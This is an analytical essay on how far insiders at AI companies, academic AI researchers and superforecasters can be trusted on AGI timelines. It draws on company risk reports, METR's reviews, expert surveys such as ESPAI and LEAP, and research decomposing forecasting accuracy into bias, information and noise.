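In one case, outside evidence about a company's models was better than the company's own. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, largely because its own tests had found the model incapable of such work in key areas and nobody had publicly reported otherwise.

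Productivity surveys that point the other way have the same problem. Anthropic's staff reported large gains from Mythos, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question they were given and how long they spent answering it. Someone who works with a model every day may still be bad at judging how much time it saves.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that its overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in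 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of anything it had observed in current models. That expectation presumably draws on internal forecasts like those that METR saw and could not describe. The filing gave investors the conclusion but not the forecasts. METR, which had access to much of the same data, thought a roughly twofold speed-up had already happened.

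### How long the lead lasts

Some private evidence becomes public within weeks. For the rest, the disclosures give a few rough gaps.

| Evidence | Known inside | Public | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's use of agents | Mid-August 2026 | 6 September 2026 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents' success at research tasks | October 2026 | 18 November 2026 | 3 to 7 weeks |
| Astra, from its appearance in training records to release | By 20 July 2026 | Autumn 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
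| Anthropic's private doubts about "not yet by a factor of 2" | August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

The estimate for Astra is a minimum, since OpenAI was already training the model on 20 July and some staff must have known of its abilities earlier. A company can also hold back its best model longer for safety reasons or because it needs the computing power for something else. Six months is therefore a fairly generous allowance for the usual lead in models. Methods and computing plans can stay secret for longer, although companies now have to disclose some plans when they list on the stock market. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the computing commitments revealed in Anthropic's prospectus at roughly $800 billion.

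A change in the pace of progress stays private longest, because it takes time to notice even with full access. Suppose progress on Epoch AI's index speeds up from 14 points a year to about 27, which is 1.9 times as fast. After two months, the best model is about two points above the old trend. The uncertainty in a single model's score is about that large, so nobody could be confident that anything had changed. After six months, the gap is more than six points and easy to notice. The public sees the same models two to four months later, so it would need about eight to ten months to notice the change, compared with six for insiders. This estimate is rough because it uses Epoch AI's rate for Anthropic's index, but METR's assessment came out about a year after the faster pace began.

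Even after a model is released, some evidence about what it can do remains effectively private because few outsiders can afford to gather it. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. An academic could use the same model but would rarely see what it does with that much computing power.

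### What a lead is worth in years

Kinniment and colleagues find that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a company's internal models are six months ahead of the public ones, their time horizon should be longer by a factor of

2^(6 / 3.6) = 2^1.67 ≈ 3.2.

If public models can handle 27-hour tasks, insiders would be working with a model that can handle tasks of about 86 hours, or two working weeks. An outsider who knows the trend already expects public models to reach 86 hours in six months. An outsider who forgot that companies are ahead of their public releases would put AGI six months too late, and one who assumed a four-month lead would put it two months too late. Both errors are small compared with the 26 years between the experts' 25% and 75% dates in LEAP.

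It is different if the private evidence concerns the slope of the trend. Say that AGI is T years away at the old pace, and that insiders discover that progress is now k times as fast and will stay that way. The remaining time falls to T / k, so the date moves forward by

T × (1 − 1/k).

The table shows this shift for k = 2, METR's central estimate, and for k = 1.3 and k = 3, which METR would not find surprising.

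| Time to AGI at the old pace | Shift from a six-month lead | Shift if k = 1.3 | Shift if k = 2 | Shift if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.5 years | 0.7 years | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| 10 years | 0.5 years | 2.3 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| 24 years | 0.5 years | 5.5 years | 12 years | 16 years |

The bottom row roughly matches the LEAP experts' median date of 2050. Evidence about the slope matters most to people with the longest timelines. They are mostly outsiders and are the least likely to have that evidence.

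However, few forecasters should move their dates by the full amount in the table. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain. A forecaster may put AGI in 2050 because they expect problems with judgement, physical experiments or cost, which faster progress on benchmarks might do little to solve. The calculation also assumes that the new pace lasts. Progress could speed up further if AI's help with research keeps growing, or slow down again if computing power runs short.

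*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) shows how an outsider can separate these points. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, moved strongly towards shorter timelines because AI was already better at AI research than Davidson had realised and was also improving faster. But Davidson moved only moderately towards expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which automated research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The observed speed-up came mostly from additional AI labour, without a matching acceleration in computing power. Davidson thinks this shows that a shortage of computing for experiments is not yet holding research back severely, though it could later.

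### Learning from what insiders believe

Davidson changed a forecast without seeing the redacted evidence. This is reasonable because Davidson could learn from the reported conclusions of people who had seen it, much as a patient can learn from a doctor's diagnosis without being able to read the scan.

Mowshowitz thinks that outsiders should have moved toward short timelines much earlier. Insiders had been saying loudly for months that their private information pointed to short timelines, so nobody should have been surprised when it did. This complaint rests on the sound principle that if you fully expect some evidence to persuade you, you should already be persuaded.

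How far an outsider should move depends on how often insiders would say the same thing without good evidence. Take an outsider who thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's internal results strongly support AGI within a few years. Suppose that if the results do, an insider would say "AGI is close" 90% of the time, and that if they don't, the insider would still say it 30% of the time. After hearing it, the outsider's probability should rise to

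(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%.

If the insider would make the statement 80% of the time even without strong results, the same calculation gives only 22%. The statement then gives outsiders almost no evidence, even if it is sincere and the results are strong.

AI company researchers probably expect AGI sooner than outsiders partly because of selection, and not only because of inside knowledge. People who think AGI is close have more reason to join a company that is trying to build it. Suppose that a third of AI researchers expect AGI by 2035, and that they are four times as likely as the others to take such a job. Then two thirds of the company's researchers will already expect AGI by 2035 when they join, before they have seen anything private.

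Outsiders can partly get round this selection problem by looking at how individual employees' forecasts change. Selection affects where an employee's forecast starts, but it doesn't explain why the same employee moves from 2035 to 2030 after six months with a new model. The influence of colleagues may explain it, since people who work together tend to move towards each other's views. A survey that asked AI company staff for their AGI timelines when they joined and every few months afterwards would be more informative than another average of forecasts. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, but its sample of insiders is too small for this.

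Money is another reason for caution. *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing to raise capital for its AI build-out. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the business plan centers on having AI do AI research, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Investors who doubt that this will happen soon have little reason to finance $800 billion of computing, so staff who own shares gain when investors believe it. Even if none of them lie, this can skew what staff say publicly, for example if only the optimists talk to journalists.

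Confidentiality makes both problems worse. Outsiders can ask an ordinary expert for reasons and trust the forecast less if those reasons are bad. But an insider can reply, perhaps truthfully, that the reasons are secret, and outsiders then can't judge how strong they are.

### Reasons to believe insiders anyway

US investors can sue over materially false statements in a prospectus, so a company has to be more careful there than in an interview. This makes a prospectus a good source for facts such as revenue and contracts but a much weaker one for forecasts, because an honest expectation that turns out to be wrong is not a false statement. Anthropic's claim to have met its threshold rests on expectations. Lawyers also encourage companies to disclose every risk they can think of, so a warning about rapid AI progress in a prospectus might reflect caution about lawsuits more than a belief about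 timelines.

AI companies also have incentives to understate their progress. A company that admits to crossing a safety threshold may have to take on new duties, and rapid progress can alarm regulators as well as attract investors. Anthropic's public statement in August made the acceleration sound smaller than the private version did. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic also plays down the danger in the prospectus and tries to sound like a normal company. So an outsider should consider who a statement is for before deciding whether it overstates or understates progress.

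Some insiders have also made statements that seem to go against their employers' interests. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown the same month. A sceptic could answer that warning about a product's power also advertises it, and that a slowdown binding every company would keep today's leaders ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic states in its prospectus that it will not slow down on its own. The calls are still some evidence of sincere belief, because mandatory rules would burden the companies, but they would be stronger evidence if a company had acted on them unilaterally.

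Evaluators such as METR best answer the worry about financial bias. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. Its staff found more acceleration than they had expected, so they weren't simply confirming what they already believed. But one member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic decided what METR could examine, and midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities.

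With these limits, an outsider can probably give METR's conclusion more weight than the same conclusion from an employee. In the calculation above, this would be like lowering the 80% chance of hearing "AGI is close" without strong results to about 30%. But METR reported a rate of progress on one kind of task at one company, not a date for AGI, and everyone still has to work out what that rate implies about the date.

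Outsiders can also draw useful conclusions from limited data. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this figure alone, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that coding agents must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with it. Kwa also estimated output per researcher, whereas METR later measured the pace of model improvement. Still, Kwa's estimate predicted METR's November findings better than the expectation of little or no acceleration did.

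### Dated forecasts by company leaders

If private evidence helps with forecasting, company leaders should do well on near-term predictions, since they see more of it than almost anyone. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a public record of such predictions. The table combines this record with two targets OpenAI set itself and one forecast that Todd picks out.

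| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Missed |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | A breakthrough by AI in mathematics (made in July 2025) | Hit |
| OpenAI | An automated research intern by September 2026 | Hit, by OpenAI's own measurements |
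| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Pending |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI in five to ten years | Pending |

By early September 2026, the Ledger had settled five forecasts and graded only one a hit, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who does not run a company. This looks bad for company leaders, but the Ledger collects the loudest predictions, and people remember predictions partly because they were extreme. It also grades a forecast that comes true a few months late the same as one that never comes true. Altman's forecast about agents joining the workforce in 2025 is an example. They did not noticeably do so that year, but by August 2026 they were running for more hours than the human staff in OpenAI's research organisation.

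The forecasts that came true need the same scrutiny. Schmidt's was bold, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd reports that AI then seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But Schmidt had left Google's leadership years earlier, so his success is weak evidence that current inside knowledge helps. OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month after the company declared this goal met, its agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks when they had no help. The two claims are compatible because the definition allows for human direction, but a stricter judge might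 not have counted the forecast as correct. OpenAI also had some control over the outcome, since it chose both what to predict and what to build.

Other forecasts are too vague to grade or have not come due. Altman has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon". When the economist Tyler Cowen suggested two and a half years for companies of two or three people, Altman thought it would be sooner. LEAP asked its panel a harder question, about three companies with at most five employees each and valuations of at least $10 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert gave this an even chance by the end of 2032, which is compatible with Altman's forecast.

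Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as they expect. Around 2025, these leaders predicted AGI between 2026 and 2029, one to four years away. The rule stretches that to one to 12 years, or 2026 to 2037, which is still well before LEAP's median of 2050. However, the rule comes from events a year or two ahead, and nobody knows whether it holds for something as large as AGI. If leaders are wrong about what remains to be invented, AGI could take much more than three times as long as they expect.

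The forecasts that Altman and Amodei missed were about how much work AI would be doing in the wider world, whereas OpenAI's target for its research intern was about a system it was building for its own use. Seven forecasts are far too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect private evidence to help more with forecasts about a company's own systems, since an unreleased model reveals more about what the company can build next than about how quickly others will put it to work.

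## What academic AI researchers know without access to unreleased models

Academic AI researchers understand the methods behind the leading models, but few of them can use a model before its release or afford to train anything on the same scale. Company researchers have both subject knowledge and private evidence, so comparing them with academics helps to separate the effects of the two. If academics expect AGI at about the same time as superforecasters, and company researchers expect it much earlier, then subject knowledge probably doesn't explain the company researchers' confidence. If academics agree with company researchers, the company researchers' timelines can be explained without private evidence.

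In LEAP's first three waves, computer scientists forecast much like the other experts, and experts as a whole expected only slightly faster progress than superforecasters. So knowing how the models work doesn't seem to change people's forecasts much. LEAP has too few insiders to test whether access to unreleased models does.

### What academics may see better

Some academics study what a given kind of system cannot do. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation for each word it produces. This limit largely goes away when the model writes out its intermediate steps and reads them back, so someone who relied on it might have wrongly expected language models to stay bad at long calculations. Engineers can often change a design in this way, so a proof about one design is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.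 Limits on all possible computers presumably apply to human brains too, and if so, they can't prevent machines from reaching human level.

Academics also build many of the benchmarks, and they know how scores can mislead, for instance when test questions have leaked into the training data. This gives them an advantage over people who take scores at face value, but it can also make them too skeptical. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in the FrontierMath benchmark, and having new mathematical ideas. Models went from 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, and by then they were solving open problems too. The same skepticism has been more justified for AI research itself, where OpenAI's agents still often fail without help.

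Academics are freer than company staff to work on approaches other than large language models. If AGI needs an idea that the companies are neglecting, an academic may be the first to notice. But academics can notice that something is missing without knowing how long it will take to find, and those who have spent their careers on a rival approach have some reason to hope that the dominant one will stall.

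AI researchers themselves think cheaper computing has contributed more to progress than new ideas have. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked them how progress over the past decade would have changed with only half as much of each input. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress most, while less researcher effort or fewer advances in algorithms would have reduced it least. If they are right, the inputs academics know most about are the least important of those surveyed, although respondents thought every input had mattered substantially.

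### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

That question comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the Berkeley research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 answered. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so about 250 people estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 specific tasks.

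One question was when machines, without help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming no major disruption to science. This milestone is harder to reach than LEAP's AGI in some ways, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while under LEAP's definition AI can cost up to five times as much. It is easier in another way, because the machines don't have to be for sale.

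The 50% date for human-level AI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two. But for the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both of those surveys, the average date moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the tasks moved later. Respondents can't have reached their new date for human-level AI by combining their forecasts for those tasks. They may have been thinking of harder tasks that weren't on the list, or their general impression of the field may have changed.

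AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and posted the results in September 2026. AI progressed quickly in between, so the researchers' answers could differ from what insiders were saying that autumn even if both groups were equally good forecasters.

Newer surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about things other than timelines. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers about what worried them most, and the team disclaims any "predictive power" for the answers. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 51% of researchers said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, but the question included no date. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more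 than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This is poor evidence about their timelines, because they could want this either because they expect AGI soon or because they think current models are already dangerous.

### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers that AI Impacts invited in 2023 didn't take part. If their average date for a milestone differs from the respondents' by ten years, the average for everyone invited is 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 years away from the published one. AI Impacts tried to reduce this problem by keeping the invitation vague, offering payment and sending many reminders, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. The *FAQ* also notes that the University College London survey had a response rate of only 4%.

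AI Impacts could measure some of the response bias. People who had taken their undergraduate degrees in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the other respondents did. If they made up 40% of the people invited, they would be about 34% of the respondents, and restoring their share would make the average date roughly 0.06 × 11 ≈ 0.7 years earlier. This small correction covers only a difference that AI Impacts could look up. Nobody knows whether researchers who find talk of human-level AI silly were more likely to delete the email. AI Impacts' best check for this concerns extinction risk, where the median answer was the same among people who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines. The dates may not be equally robust.

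The survey's "published author" category is also broad. It includes company staff as well as academics, and a student with one paper on medical images counts as much as a professor who works on language models. The median respondent had spent five years in their area of AI. ESPAI is therefore evidence about people who know the subject, most of whom probably had no private evidence from a leading company, rather than about academics specifically. LEAP's 76 computer scientists are a more select but much smaller group.

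### Two questions about the same thing

Another random group of ESPAI respondents answered a different version of the question about human-level AI. They estimated when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every task.

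This is strange because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the unprocessed answers. The table shows the medians.

| What respondents estimated | Every task | Every occupation |
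|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the question about tasks. This can't explain much of the gap, because the forecast for occupations reaches 20% in 2051, when the forecast for tasks is already a little over 50%. For the assumption to account for that difference, respondents would have to think there is about a 60% chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent human-level AI by mid-century.

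When AI Impacts asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often chose computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in the sciences. This makes it less likely that they thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

A third possibility is that they read the occupation question as asking when employers will replace people. The survey told them to "think feasibility, not adoption", but the instruction is easy to miss. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, misreads the question as requiring "economic deployment", so busy researchers could have misread it too.

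Adamczewski found a pattern that fits this explanation. For 2080 and 2100, the answers about occupations cluster near 0% and near 100%, while the answers about tasks do not. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a real division between believers and sceptics should appear in both sets of answers. More likely, respondents read the occupation question in two different ways.

The order of the questions may also have mattered. People who got the occupation question first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and thinking about specific jobs brings obstacles to mind. They most often named jobs close to their own as the last to be automated, perhaps because people see the difficulties best in work they know.

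Adamczewski proposes combining the two sets of answers, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This stops journalists from picking the more exciting number. Adamczewski finds that they have reported the task date far more widely. But combining the answers makes sense only if both questions measure the same belief. If many respondents treated the second question as one about adoption, the task date is the better guide to when researchers expect AGI.

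### What the framing effects imply about reasoning

Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. But because the versions were assigned at random, the typical person who answered 20 years would probably have answered about 70 if they had received the other one. A good part of that gap is excusable, because people read the two versions differently.

Another framing effect is harder to excuse because the event and its definition were the same for everyone. ESPAI gave half of its respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave the other half a year and asked for the probability. The combined forecast put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. Many researchers evidently have no settled date in mind and construct one when asked. The format of a question can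 also matter far more than which group answers it, since this 17-year difference is nearly six times the three-year gap between LEAP's experts and superforecasters.

Academics' inconsistency across question formats counts against their cognitive parity only if the other groups are more consistent. AI Impacts notes that, in a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, a group of respondents gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when asked in a different format. Superforecasters practise turning beliefs into probabilities, so they would probably be more consistent, while economists have no obvious advantage. Giving ESPAI's two versions to random halves of each group would be a cheap way to find out.

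### Mathematics, and other forecasts that have come due

ESPAI's 2023 respondents estimated when AI could solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven chosen in 2000 to carry a million-dollar prize. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by about 2050, 27 years after the survey. According to Todd, the median in the December 2024 survey was about 2054.

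In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By that proof, the 2024 median was about 28 years too late. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. One could therefore deny that AI solved the problem alone, but a date in the 2050s would still seem much too late.

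The survey's definition makes the miss slightly worse, because a task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year. OpenAI had its solution by September 2026, so the milestone arguably became feasible in the autumn of 2025, within a year of the survey.

A median of 2054 does leave some chance of an early solution. As a rough illustration, assume that the chance is the same every year. If the median is m years away, the probability of a solution within t years is

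1 − 2^(−t/m).

With m = 30 and t = 2, this is about 4.5%. Events with a 4.5% chance do happen, so one such miss doesn't prove the respondents were badly calibrated. But the 2023 respondents had a second miss, putting AI's ability to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals 22 years away, in about 2045. The two misses are closely related, so they count for less than two independent ones would.

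Other forecasters did little better. Todd, who is more bullish than most of the LEAP panel, gave AI a 7% chance of this kind of breakthrough by December 2027. The formula gives almost the same figure for the researchers, since 1 − 2^(−3/30) ≈ 6.7%. Eric Schmidt, who predicted a breakthrough, was a rare exception. A larger sample would not have helped, because averaging doesn't remove an error that most forecasters share.

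Most AI researchers aren't mathematicians, which may matter because they had to judge how hard the problems are as well as how fast AI would improve. The 2023 respondents gave AI at least even odds of being able to build a payment website from scratch by 2028. Models now complete day-long software tasks, so this forecast looks like a much smaller error, if it is one at all.

In LEAP's eighth wave, panellists forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, a question closer to the researchers' own subject. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. According to Todd, models reached three hours in April, the month the survey opened. Subject knowledge and forecasting skill gave little advantage over the public on this question.

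### Whether building a technology teaches people to predict it

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may lack general forecasting skill. That skill is hard for researchers to develop because they seldom get a score for a prediction about the whole field, though they find out within weeks whether an idea works. A typical respondent, with five years in an area, hasn't worked there long enough to see the outcome of a ten-year forecast.

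The objection applies to the other groups too, since nobody has had much practice at forecasting AI decades ahead. But it weakens the assumption that technical expertise alone earns researchers extra trust on dates. Their knowledge is more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a certain weakness of current models is likely to remain after the next round of training.

Many researchers also don't seem to know how much they disagree with one another. In ESPAI, 44% of respondents said their view on human-level AI differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% said "a lot". But in Adamczewski's figures for the task question, about 30% of respondents put the 50% date either less than seven years away or more than 50 years away, while the median was 20 years. If disagreement with a peer is a reason to revise a forecast, many of these researchers have a reason to revise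 theirs that they don't know about.

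## Whether superforecasters' skill carries over to AGI

Superforecasters have a long record of scored predictions, which most AI researchers lack, but hardly any of those predictions were about AI. If they are peers of AI researchers on AGI, it is because their good judgement makes up for having less evidence. This requires their judgement to be as good on AGI as it was on the questions they were scored on.

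### How tournaments measured the skill

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent Cold War analysts disagreed deeply about how the conflict was going and what would come next, which made it unclear what "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in the IARPA forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015.

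A typical question was whether the European Union would make Serbia a candidate for membership by the end of 2011. It opened four months before the deadline, and the answer was no. According to *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), IARPA mixed subjects as different as bond yields, Ebola and Arctic sea ice to measure general ability while minimizing the role of specialist knowledge. The project let each year's new superforecasters work together the following year.

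The tournament used the Brier score, which averages squared errors, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happens. The score is

[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.047.

Someone who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. On forecasts made thirty days before the answers were known, superforecasters averaged 0.08 and untrained volunteers working alone averaged 0.19. Only about 20% of the questions ended in a change from the status quo, so a person who knew that rate and said 20% every time would have scored about 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is better than the untrained volunteers did.

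If two of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave every event a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. A better forecaster gives a 50% chance to four of the events, including the two that happen, and no chance to the other six. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, since half of the 50% events happened and none of the others did, but the Brier score improves from 0.16 to (4 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.10. The whole improvement comes from telling likely events from unlikely ones, which usually takes some knowledge of the subject.

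### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues studied why some people forecast better than others. They illustrate their answer with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. The Brier scores in this table follow from their example.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.188 |
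| Informed: has seen the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Biased: thinks heads comes up 60% of the time | 36% | 0.200 |
| Noisy: mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The informed forecaster and the noisy one give the same mixture of answers, so the only way to tell which of them knows something is to compare their answers with the results over many rounds.

In the full model, every event has a hidden score, Z\*, which is the sum of everything that bears on the event. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster makes their own estimate of Z\*, called Z, from the signals they notice.

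- **Bias** is the average of Z minus the average of Z\*.
- **Information** is the covariance of Z and Z\*, meaning how closely the reading follows the truth. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is omniscience.
- **Noise** is whatever variance in Z is left over.

The effects interact, because good information does little for a forecaster whose judgments are very noisy. Satopää and colleagues therefore changed the components one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged the results. The last column below shows each component's share of the superforecasters' total advantage, calculated from their figures.

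| Component | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 32% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 50% |

Unlike the untrained individuals, superforecasters also had training and teammates. But the shares are almost the same when superforecasters are compared with ordinary teams that had training, so selection for talent seems to work in the same way. The model gives a 90% probability that superforecasters were less biased than untrained individuals, while it is practically certain that they had more information and less noise.

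Information corresponds roughly to evidential parity, and bias and noise to cognitive parity. On that reading, about five sixths of the superforecasters' advantage was cognitive. The match isn't exact, because information in the model includes only the signals a forecaster uses. Two people who read the same newspaper can differ in information if one spots a clue the other misses.

This result gives some support to the claim that superforecasters' judgement makes up for what they don't know about AI. But it compares them with volunteers from the general public, not with AI researchers, whose forecasts may well be less noisy than the average volunteer's.

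The half of superforecasters' advantage that comes from low noise also shrinks when groups are compared. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. If four untrained forecasters have independent noise of 1.02 each, their average has noise of 1.02 / 4 ≈ 0.26, slightly below a single superforecaster's. LEAP's medians combine dozens of people, so low noise should help the superforecasters' median much less than it helps one superforecaster who disagrees with one economist.

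That leaves bias, and its direction matters. Untrained volunteers expected too much change, while the superforecasters' average forecast was close to the true rate. The forecasting website Metaculus publishes the instructions it gives its own AI forecasters, which include the advice that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome." This advice is sound when only a fifth of questions end in change. In a field where change keeps exceeding expectations, the same habit could make a forecaster less accurate.

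### From months to decades

Satopää and colleagues analysed questions that were open for no more than 180 days. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, 2047, is more than 40 times that far away. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* limits its claim about their record to accuracy "over short time horizons."

Someone forecasting Serbia's EU candidacy can look up how long earlier applicants waited. Nobody has built AGI, so a forecaster has to choose what to compare it to. Inventions that changed the whole economy are rare and mostly took decades to do it, while AI benchmarks are plentiful and AI systems have lately beaten them within a few years. The choice between these comparisons can determine the forecast before the forecaster applies any skill.

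Forecasters also get little feedback on long-range questions. A tournament player might answer a hundred questions in a year and see nearly all the results, but a 40-year career has room for only two consecutive 20-year forecasts, and the forecaster would see the second result only at retirement.

Some evidence suggests that skill fades slowly as forecasters look further ahead. In the IARPA data, superforecasters' lead over other trained teams 60 days before a question resolved came mostly from lower noise and bias. Information contributed little at that point, and more as the date approached. This makes sense, because when there is little to know yet, forecasters differ mainly in the mistakes they avoid. If the pattern continued, it would favour superforecasters on AGI, but going from 60 days to 20 years is a very large extrapolation. The reasoning also depends on having a known base rate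 to stay close to. Without one, nobody can tell whether a forecast of 2047 is unbiased or wrong by decades.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no strong evidence that forecasts on AI questions were worse about two years ahead than less than a year ahead. This offers limited reassurance because the forecasts only narrowly beat chance, so they had little accuracy to lose.

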